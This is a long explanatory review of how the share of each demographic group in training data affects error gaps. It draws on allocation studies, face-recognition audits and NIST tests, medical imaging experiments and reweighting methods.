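Having a minimum share of each group mattered most in the two image datasets. In CIFAR-4, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training pictures. In ISIC, it rose sharply when less than 20% of the training images came from patients aged 55 or over. Overall error was less sensitive to group shares in the other three datasets, though the best allocation always included some examples from each group.

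Across intermediate allocations, overall error hardly changed, while the errors of individual groups often changed considerably, as the formula predicts. In the example with a 10% minority, raising the minority's share of the training data from 15% to 40% lowers its error from 13.3% to 5%, while the average error stays within 0.3 points of its minimum. Developers can therefore often choose an allocation that favours the group with worse results without raising the average error much.

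Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a similar plateau with four groups. They used a mathematical model to calculate average accuracy for 117,649 allocations, weighting each group equally. The balanced allocation scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all allocations scored above 91.8%. Some substantially unbalanced allocations scored almost as well as the balanced one.

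Rolf and colleagues also tried importance weighting, which gives examples from under-represented groups more weight in training, and group-robust training, which minimises the worst group's error. These methods helped most when one group's share was very small, but they helped less than a better allocation of the training data did.

The fitted constants varied between datasets. In CIFAR-4, τ was close to zero for both groups, so pictures of vehicles did little to reduce errors on animals. In Goodreads, Mooc and Adult, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group itself. In ISIC, images of older patients improved the results for younger patients, but the reverse effect was small. The exponents also differed between groups, although the derivation of the best allocation assumes they are equal.

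A developer planning a dataset needs to use the formula before collecting most of the data. Rolf and colleagues therefore estimated the formula's constants from a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre. They used these to calculate which allocation of a larger dataset would minimise the error in whichever genre did worse. On average, this allocation produced a lower error in the worse genre than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to their population shares, without raising overall error.

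But the recommended share for one genre varied widely across ten different pilot samples. For a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.0002 to 0.04. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from 0.00002 to 0.82, or from less than one review to 32,800. The best share in hindsight was about 0.07. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such estimates as one signal among many.

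Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had similar trouble fitting the formula to chest X-ray results. When they divided patients by sex, their estimate of τ for one group was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of about 13,746. They attribute the instability to groups whose results don't improve with a larger share, which leaves no curve to fit. Whether a larger share helps seems to depend on how clearly the model's internal numbers separate the groups. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-offs than for setting quotas.

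### What the theory assumes

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out that the learning curves used by Chen and colleagues assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. New data often come from another hospital or year. Rolf and colleagues' formula also implies that every extra example reduces error or leaves it unchanged, whichever group the example comes from.

Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their own skin-lesion data. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 available training images, all of benign lesions. The researchers trained one model with these images and one without, then tested both on images from the other studies. Including the SONIC images enlarged the training set by 77%, but the model gave a malignant lesion a higher score than a benign one slightly less often, 89.0% of the time compared with 90.5% without them.

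Even when groups are equally represented, a limited sample can hurt one group more than another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when groups share one model, the same inaccuracy in the model can affect one group more because the groups' inputs differ. For example, if a lender's model slightly misjudges the effect of debt, the mistake matters more for a group whose debts vary widely.

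Poorly measured inputs can make a model less accurate for one group than another, even with unlimited data on both. Khani and Liang (2019) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that this can happen even when the same amount of random error is added to everyone's inputs.

The theory's most important assumption is that the labels are right. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. Rolf and colleagues warn that if annotators systematically misrepresent some groups, an allocation that maximises accuracy on those annotators' labels will not serve the real goal. In the earlier example, the strict bank branch recorded 15 of group B's 45 good borrowers as defaulters. More records from that branch would reduce variance, so the model's predictions for group B would settle more firmly around a repayment rate of 30% instead of the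 true 45%. The measured error would also fall, because the bank would measure it against the branch's own records.

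## Face recognition and face analysis after the training data were diversified

Wrong labels are mostly not a problem with photographs of faces, because whether two pictures show the same person is a matter of fact. Developers of face systems have also tried harder than most to vary their training data, so their work provides some of the best evidence on whether doing so reduces bias.

### What a face system can get wrong

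Face analysis estimates characteristics such as sex or age from one picture. A wrong estimate may insult the person or shut them out of a service that depends on it. Face verification compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller's face against a passport photo. Identification searches a database for people who resemble the face in a picture, as police do with images from security cameras.

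Verification and identification usually rely on the same method. A model turns each picture into a representation, here a list of numbers, and a formula scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false match occurs when the system matches pictures of two different people, and a missed match occurs when it fails to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. On a phone, a missed match delays the owner by a few seconds, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

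### The Gender Shades audit and its sequel

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing test sets were poorly suited to this. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the Fitzpatrick skin types, and the three darkest counted as "darker".

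The table gives the share of each group that each service misclassified in spring 2017.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The make-up of a test set can hide such gaps. If IBM's service had made errors at these rates on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

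Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the pattern, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin and the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were consistent and sharp. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this subset and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could have been as high as 11%, still less than half the rate for darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, so skin colour itself may not have been the cause.

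All three companies soon released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to about 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% at Face++, and from 34.7% to 17% at IBM. Overall error had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did worse, with Amazon's service misclassifying 31.4% of darker women and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, 22.5%. The gap suggests that public criticism had pushed the other three to act, though nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier performance.

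### How much credit the new training data deserve

Both audits used the same photographs, so dark or badly lit pictures can't have made the early errors unavoidable. Identifying which change to the software removed the errors is much harder, because neither Microsoft nor IBM published an experiment that changed only the data. Microsoft listed three changes: it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier itself. According to Quartz, IBM said that its new service used "different training data and different recognition capabilities".

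The companies may also have tuned their systems to the test. The photographs came from public websites, and the first paper described them well enough for anyone to reassemble the set. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17%. The figures differ largely because IBM counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. None of these results shows that the companies' systems had become better at matching faces.

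### Adding faces from one group at a time

Researchers can change only the training data and keep everything else fixed, which the companies did not do. In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated the situation of a developer who learns that a system performs poorly on one group and can afford one more round of data collection. They trained a verification model on images of people from a single racial group, added people from that group or another in steps, and retrained the model from scratch after each step. They repeated this with three datasets and three model designs. The largest dataset, BUPT, supplied 5,000 people from each of four groups, which it labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.

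The researchers measured how often a pair of pictures of the same person scored higher than a pair showing two different people, which avoids depending on one threshold. This measure, the AUC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect model. Adding faces from any group raised the AUC for every group. In all three datasets, the group that started with the worst results improved far more when the added faces came from that group than when they came from any other. This supports the strategy the companies said they had adopted.

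However, the group with the worst results is not always the one missing from the training data. In the VMER dataset, each group gained most from faces of its own members, though this advantage shrank as the initial training set grew, as expected from the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues. In BUPT, African and Caucasian faces improved the results for Asian and Indian people more than Asian and Indian faces did. The researchers could not explain this pattern, which remained after they controlled for the fact that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures.

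Adding Caucasian faces to BUPT also widened the gap between the best and worst groups, even when the model had not previously been trained on any. The model already did best on Caucasian people, and the new faces improved its results for them further. Adding African faces narrowed the gap, because African people had the lowest AUC. A developer who adds whichever group is missing from the training data may therefore widen the gap while improving the results for everyone.

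Training on equal numbers of faces from each racial group does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed. A model trained on a balanced set had the same overall accuracy as one trained on another mix, but its accuracy varied more between racial groups.

These experiments are much smaller than commercial training. Clearview AI, a company that supplies face searches, has reported collecting 30 billion images. Hong and colleagues also studied groups that were entirely absent from the training data at first, which is rarer in practice than groups with too few members. BUPT's racial labels are rough because they come partly from people's nationality and partly from Face++'s automated guesses.

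### A matched comparison in deepfake detection

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Talking-Bench*, ran a stricter comparison on a different task, distinguishing real videos of people talking from software-generated ones. In one experiment, they trained four detectors on two sets of videos that differed only in demographic make-up. The sets matched in size, number of individuals, ratio of real to fake videos and mix of generating software. One set was balanced by sex, race and age, while the other was 65% male, 40% White and 11% Black.

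The table shows how many fakes each detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of real videos. It also shows the largest difference between groups in the share of real or fake videos that the detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Fakes caught, unbalanced training | Fakes caught, balanced training | Largest gap, unbalanced | Largest gap, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 66.7% | 86.9% | 39.2 points | 25.1 points |
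| FTCN | 18.6% | 28.4% | 35.4 points | 13.6 points |
| TALL | 57.9% | 67.0% | 17.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Adapter | 62.3% | 78.9% | 26.7 points | 19.4 points |

Balanced training did better in every row, and on both measures in a comparison with about twice as many training videos. These results are persuasive because they are consistent, but the individual numbers are shaky. The test set has 291 real videos, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows no false alarms, and one odd video can shift the threshold considerably. In the larger comparison, the gap for Xception was 22 points with balanced training (95% interval 10 to 36) and 29 without (24 to 50), so the intervals overlap. They also don't include the variation from retraining the detectors.

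Another problem is that the real and fake videos in the standard test show different people. When Wu and colleagues tested the detectors on real and fake videos of the same people, AUC fell from over 99% to between 42% and 55%, which is about chance level. They conclude that the detectors had partly learned to recognise identities instead of forgery. Balanced data may have helped the detectors use this shortcut, and the result may not carry over to detectors that don't use it, let alone to face matching.

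### NIST's tests of face matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests finished software that developers submit. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 algorithms from most of the industry at the time and reported that the majority performed differently across demographic groups. In verification, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

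Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* that NIST tested searches on an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and found more false matches for African American women. Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

Some algorithms developed in Asia had no similarly large gap between Asian and white faces in verification. Their developers may have trained them on more Asian faces. According to the homeland security news site HSToday, Grother called this "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but stressed that the study had not investigated causes. A developer's location is only a rough guide to its training data and results. In the 2017 audit, the Chinese service Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group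 and misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

A face recognition algorithm can be highly accurate even when its error rate is many times higher for one group than for another. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, which implies a rate of 0.01% for white men. The algorithm therefore correctly rejects 99.9% of strangers among Black women and 99.99% among white men. The association, which represents companies that sell such systems, has also pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

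Small rates can still matter a great deal in a search. If f is the false match rate and a database holds N strangers, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

In a search against 1,000 strangers, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% at the rate for white men and 63% at the rate for Black women. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. An operator would set a stricter threshold for a search, but a threshold that suits white men would still expose Black women to more false matches.

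NIST has since turned its comparison into a running table, *FRTE Demographics*, which it was still updating in March 2025. For each algorithm, the table's main measure is the highest error rate of any group divided by the geometric mean across groups, so 1 means parity. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that in July 2022 nearly all the ratios for missed matches were between 1 and 2, while those for false matches ranged from about 6 to over 300. The systems recognised the same person about equally well in every group, but they were far more likely to mistake one person for another in some groups than in others.

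The same product can look fair or unfair depending on the comparison. Corsight AI announced that its false match rates were equal for Black and white people, among both men and women. In NIST's July 2022 results, which compare more groups, its worst false match rate was about 21 times the average. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research that found no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems.

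Demographic disparities and average errors are both falling among the newest algorithms that estimate age from faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers results from May 2026.

### Thresholds, photographs and resemblance

Part of the gap in false matches comes from using one threshold for everyone. Verihubs, which sells identity checks, cites an example from a 2022 NIST report. A threshold that produced one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 produced about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, about 700 times the rate. A threshold strict enough to protect the women would cause more missed matches among the men. Hong and colleagues cite research by Joseph Robinson and colleagues in which separate thresholds for each group improved accuracy in every group. But, as with the separate cut-offs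 of Hardt and colleagues, the operator then has to know each person's group. NIST's categories are approximate, since its search tests use country of birth in place of ethnicity.

Differences in how groups appear in photographs can also be mistaken for differences in their faces. Many face datasets consist of celebrity pictures, in which women wear make-up more often than men. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that some groups' faces are inherently harder to recognise. More pictures of the same kind would not remove such a difference, but better lighting or more varied pictures might.

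False matches also depend on how similarly a model represents different people. Vítor Albiero and colleagues traced lower accuracy for women to models that represented different women similarly. When Hong and colleagues added faces from a group to the training data, the model more clearly distinguished pictures of different people in that group from pictures of the same person. However, some people, such as identical twins, do look alike, and no change to the training data would entirely remove that resemblance.

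The number of false accusations a group faces also depends on how often the police search for its members. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a year-long investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches. Even if false match rates were equal across groups, innocent African Americans would face more false accusations because the police would run more searches on them.

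## Balanced training data in medicine and other prediction tasks

Many medical datasets record each patient's sex and age, so researchers can train the same model on different mixes of patients and see how each group's results change. In some of these experiments, a group's results depend heavily on its share of the training data, while in others a model trained without the group works just as well for it. The best predictor so far of how much a group's share matters is how differently the model represents the groups internally, which a developer can measure before collecting more data.

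### Two studies that support balancing

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using a US National Institutes of Health dataset of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They raised the proportion of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. They kept the size of the training set constant, and men and women had the same number of images of each disease, so neither factor could explain a difference in results.

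Models trained on only one sex had a lower AUC for the other. Even when the minority sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set of only that sex. The researchers found the same tendency in CheXpert, another large X-ray dataset, and with two other model designs. Rolf and colleagues later found a similar plateau in overall error. The X-ray results are a good argument against very small shares, but they don't show that a group needs exactly half, since the researchers tested nothing between 25% and 50%.

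Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, assembled photographs of skin disease across diverse skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Leading models had an AUC 29% to 40% lower on these photographs than in their original tests, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. Training methods meant to make models more robust could not correct this without diverse data. A later paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), reports that the collection has 656 images. The version published in *Science Advances* reports that fine-tuning existing models on these images, which means continuing to train them on the new examples, closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

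It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the darker skin in the new images, because they also showed uncommon diseases and had more reliable diagnoses. The labels may matter a good deal, since dermatologists, who often label training images, also did worse on dark skin in this study. Adding more photographs labelled by eye would therefore add more wrong labels.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools results from earlier studies, finds an AUC 7 points lower for darker skin and takes this as evidence that imbalanced training data are a major limitation, though the gap alone can't establish its cause. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, was 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on images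 closer to the variety doctors see. Differences between cameras, clinics and diseases can evidently make a model much less accurate, and the review concludes that demographic balance alone does not resolve bias.

### X-ray gaps that remain after balancing

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two X-ray datasets as Larrazabal and colleagues. Some patients in the NIH data have up to 184 images, so a few people can dominate the training. The researchers kept one image per patient and trained a separate model for each disease, with women making up 0%, 50% or 100% of the training set. They repeated this with ten random splits.

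The proportion of women affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it often did not explain the gap between the sexes. The clearest case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The model did better on men in the NIH data, even when every training image showed a woman, but better on women in CheXpert.

One explanation for the gap is that breast tissue can hide the lower part of the lungs, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes is a problem for human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, but the gap remained. The reversal between datasets also counts against this explanation, because anatomy should have much the same effect in both.

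They then trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, regardless of which dataset the model was trained on. At least part of the cause must therefore come from the NIH images or their labels, and rebalancing the training set cannot remove it. The labels may be responsible, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and earlier work found that such software tended to classify "no change from previous" as a healthy result.

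Medical equipment visible in the images may also cause bias. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, and on those who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The models had partly learned to detect the drain, so they can miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If untreated cases are more common among the women in a hospital's images than among the men, such a model will miss more of the women's cases, however many women it was trained on.

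### When the other sex's images work better

A model can even do better on a group when it is trained only on people outside that group. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, studied models that outline organs in CT scans, using two public datasets with a total of 1,582 patients. They trained one model on men and another on the same number of scans from women, then tested both on each sex. Their main measure was the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and a human annotator's.

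In the TotalSegmentator dataset, the Dice score for men's kidneys was about 6% lower when the model had trained only on women. In the AMOS dataset, the score for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher when the model had trained only on men. This gain in overlap was small, but a measure of the worst errors along the outline fell by roughly three-quarters. The result for age was similarly surprising, since a model trained on patients over 70 outlined the left kidneys of patients under 50 better than one trained on patients under 50.

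Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of organs in the training data is what matters. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres in men and 69 in women. Training on a wide range of kidneys may prepare a model for a narrower range better than the reverse. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers compared only a few training sets, and men and women differ in more than kidney volume. If it is right, developers should look for training data that covers the features that matter to the task, for which sex and age are only rough proxies.

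### Controlling sex and age together

Age and sex are often correlated in medical data; for example, the men in a dataset may be older than the women. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) separated the two by using an optimisation method to select training sets with exact proportions of each sex, age band and diagnosis from 35,884 skin lesion images. They built seven mixes of men and women with the same age balance, and three mixes of ages with equal numbers of men and women. Every test set was balanced, and they repeated each experiment with five random selections.

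The performance gap between the sexes largely followed the mix of men and women in the training data. With standard training, the model did better on men when men supplied 75% or more of the images, and better on women when women supplied all of them. When women supplied 50% to 95%, it did about equally well on both. This asymmetry resembles the kidney results, since a small share of men's images was enough to keep the model from doing worse on men, while women needed a larger share.

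AUC was always highest for patients aged 50 or under, and results generally worsened with age, even when all five age bands were equally represented. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin. They also mention a flaw that could produce the same pattern: in the youngest band, the malignant lesions came mostly from people close to 50 and the benign ones from people of all ages in the band, so a model could do well partly by recognising very young skin.

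Another weakness of the age comparison is that the training sets differed in size as well as composition. Those that favoured older patients had 2,348 images, about half as many as the 4,740 in those that favoured younger patients. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the patterns were inconsistent when they applied the models to two outside datasets. Dataset size may also explain why Katharina Sies and colleagues found no gap between the sexes in a commercial skin-cancer model trained mostly on men, since that model had learned from over 150,000 images.

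### Leaving a group out of the training data

In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) looked beyond medical images, using seven datasets, five of them tables of facts about people. They deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training examples. The table below shows the resulting gap in true positive rates between the two groups, averaged over ten runs.

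| Dataset and attribute | None deleted | 20% deleted | 80% deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 points | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 36 | 30 | 28 |
| Folktables (census), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German (credit), age | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
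| Fitzpatrick17k (skin disease), skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In most rows, the gap hardly changed. It rose significantly only for sex in the Adult data, when the researchers deleted every woman, and for sex in the NIH X-rays. The largest gaps existed before the researchers deleted any data, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have closed them. Changing labels had a much larger effect. Relabeling a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners widened the gap to 21 points, as much as deleting all the women did.

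These results apply best to simple models. For the tables, the researchers show results from logistic regression, which learns roughly one number per input. A few thousand examples from one group can be enough to estimate those numbers for everybody if the inputs affect the outcome similarly across groups. Some of the estimates are also too noisy to reveal a modest effect. The gap in the German credit data, for example, was 7 points with a standard deviation of 13. Ceccon and colleagues recommend giving priority to well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, because developers need it to notice a gap, whatever its cause.

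### Which groups gain from a larger share

Alloula and colleagues studied why a group's share of the training data matters a lot in some cases and little in others. They used four datasets: chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits. For each, they trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did this for many ways of dividing the data into two groups, including random divisions, with nine runs for each share.

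The table gives some of the results from fine-tuning the whole model. It shows how much a group's balanced accuracy changed as its share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%. Each figure is based on a straight line fitted to the 11 results and is averaged over both groups.

| Task | How the data were divided | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Frontal or side view | 3.4 points |
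| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| | At random | 0.0 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Age | 4.9 |
| | At random | −1.0 |
| Toxic online comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Mention of race | 3.7 |
| | Mention of gender | 2.3 |
| | At random | 0.8 |

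Alloula and colleagues found that none of three factors a developer might expect to matter predicted the gains in all three real datasets: a group's scarcity in the original training data, the model's initial accuracy on the group, and the imbalance between the group's outcomes. X-rays of patients with tubes or other support devices, for instance, made up less than a quarter of the original data, yet increasing their share barely improved the results for them. Initial accuracy did correlate with the gains in both the X-rays and the comments. In the comments, the correlations were very strong for both initial accuracy (0.93) and the imbalance of outcomes (−0.95).

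The researchers propose a different explanation, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A model can apply what it learns from one group to the other if people with the same outcome have similar representations (the model's internal numbers) in both groups. If the representations are far apart, the model has to learn about each group separately.

Alloula and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with half the digits coloured red and half green. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the model represented red and green digits almost as similarly as two random groups. The answer does depend on which digit is shown, and the distance between the model's representations of digits below five and the rest was about twice as large. As the hypothesis predicts, changing the share of red digits in the training data made little difference, but accuracy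 on the low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. The groups were equal in size, initial accuracy and proportion of even digits, so the other three explanations would not have predicted this difference.

### A bound on how much the share can matter

The researchers measure separation with the total variation distance. This is the largest difference, across all sets of possible representations, between the two groups' probabilities of falling in the same set. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The comparison is always between people with the same label, for example sick men and sick women.

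Now take two models that share the same representations but whose final step was trained on different mixes of the two groups. Let A₁ and A₂ be their balanced accuracies for everyone, and A₁(g) and A₂(g) their balanced accuracies for group g. If the distance is at most ε for each label, then

|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

Changing the training mix can change a group's accuracy by at most twice the distance between the groups, ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.03 and the two models' overall accuracies are 80% and 79%, the group's accuracy can differ by at most 7 percentage points.

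The proof uses the fact that if the groups differ from each other by at most ε, each also differs from the combined population by at most ε. A model classifies a sick patient correctly when the patient's representation falls in the region the model labels sick, and a healthy patient correctly when the representation falls outside it. The model's accuracy for either group is therefore within ε of its accuracy for the combined population. Applying this to both models gives 2ε, and the last term accounts for the difference between the models.

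The bound guarantees that the mix matters little when the distance is small, but it guarantees nothing when the distance is large. It is also loose, since for the skin lesions it was always above 50 points, while the largest change when the researchers retrained only the final step was about 2 points. Their estimates of the distance are rough because they compared one internal number at a time and averaged the results, and groups can match on every number separately but differ in how the numbers combine.

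The evidence that a larger distance goes with a larger effect is therefore experimental. In the three real datasets, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch. Each dataset provided only 5 to 11 ways of dividing the data, so a few groups can strongly affect the correlations.

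A correlation might also arise because something else causes both the separation and the sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues reduced the separation directly. While training an X-ray model, they penalized the distance between the average representations of frontal and side views of patients with the same label, which is a simple invariance objective. The measured separation fell by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share of the training data fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and losing useful information may be enough to make a model insensitive to its training mix. The test therefore supports the hypothesis only weakly, and the researchers call it preliminary.

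### Choosing what to balance in radiology

The hypothesis is most useful to a developer who wants to adapt a large existing model and can't balance the data in every respect. Alloula and colleagues tested this case with two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on over a million images. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far apart the models placed different groups of patients. Groups defined by how the image was taken were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex.

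The gains from balancing followed the same pattern. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or type of scanner raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 percentage points for both models according to the paper's text, or 2 according to the caption of its main chart. Balancing by sex or race made little difference. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore help its patients, including women, more by collecting enough side views than by adjusting the ratio of men to women.

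Sex and race can still matter. The models had already learned from both groups before the experiment began, so even a model fine-tuned on a 0% share of one group had seen that group before. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effects on the loss were up to ten times as steep as when they retrained only the final step. In the skin-lesion data, even fine-tuning produced a difference of 5.8 points by sex.

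Separation also can't explain why one group sometimes needs its own data more than the other does, since the distance between men and women is the same in both directions. Kidney predictions for men got worse when the training data left out men, but those for women did not get worse when it left out women. Čevora and colleagues' idea about variety would explain this difference, and it is compatible with the explanation based on separation.

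The method also needs enough people to measure the distance, because small samples make groups look further apart than they are. In the skin-lesion data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even random groups appeared well separated. A developer could then waste money on balancing groups that don't need it. Alloula and colleagues also warn that companies could use results suggesting that balancing is unnecessary as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised groups, and that a finding about white and non-white patients may not hold for a particular ethnic group.

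### Groups that the records do not name

Some of the groups a model performs poorly for are not labeled in the data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on 178,684 chest X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert. Its accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across all the groups they could define from recorded facts, such as age, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray.

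The researchers then used an algorithm to sort 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, based on the model's predictions and a second model's representations of the images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters. The lowest figure is less alarming than it looks because the algorithm grouped the images partly by the model's predictions. In that cluster, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone, and a cluster of confident positive predictions is bound to contain many of the model's false positives.

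In another, more worrying cluster, which contained unusually many men and people with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 48% among men as a whole. A developer who compared only men with women would have seen almost no gap. Several other clusters didn't closely match anything in the records, so no quota based on the records could have targeted them.

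The second-worst cluster contained many patients with pacemakers, which the original dataset did not label separately. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy for patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They could check this on only 200 images, because the rest had no pacemaker annotations.

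## Resampling and reweighting an existing dataset

A developer whose dataset has too few examples from one group often can't collect more. A bank can't add to the loans it made in 2015, and a rare disease may have only a few hundred patients. The developer can still change how much each existing example counts in training, or generate artificial examples from the real ones.

### Dropping, repeating and weighting examples

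Suppose a bank has records of 980 loans to group A and 20 to group B, and wants the two groups to count equally. It can drop 960 of group A's records at random, which leaves 20 from each group but discards most of the evidence about debt and income. It can instead include each of group B's records 49 times, which keeps all the data, but the resulting 980 records still describe only 20 people.

Importance weighting has the same effect on the average loss without any copying. Let α be a group's share of the sample and γ the share it ought to have, which is often its share of the population. The developer multiplies the loss on each of the group's examples by

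weight = γ / α

The group then contributes α × γ/α = γ of the total weight, as it would in a sample with the right mix. To give both groups equal influence, γ is 0.5 for each, so the weight is 0.5/0.02 = 25 for group B and 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 for group A.

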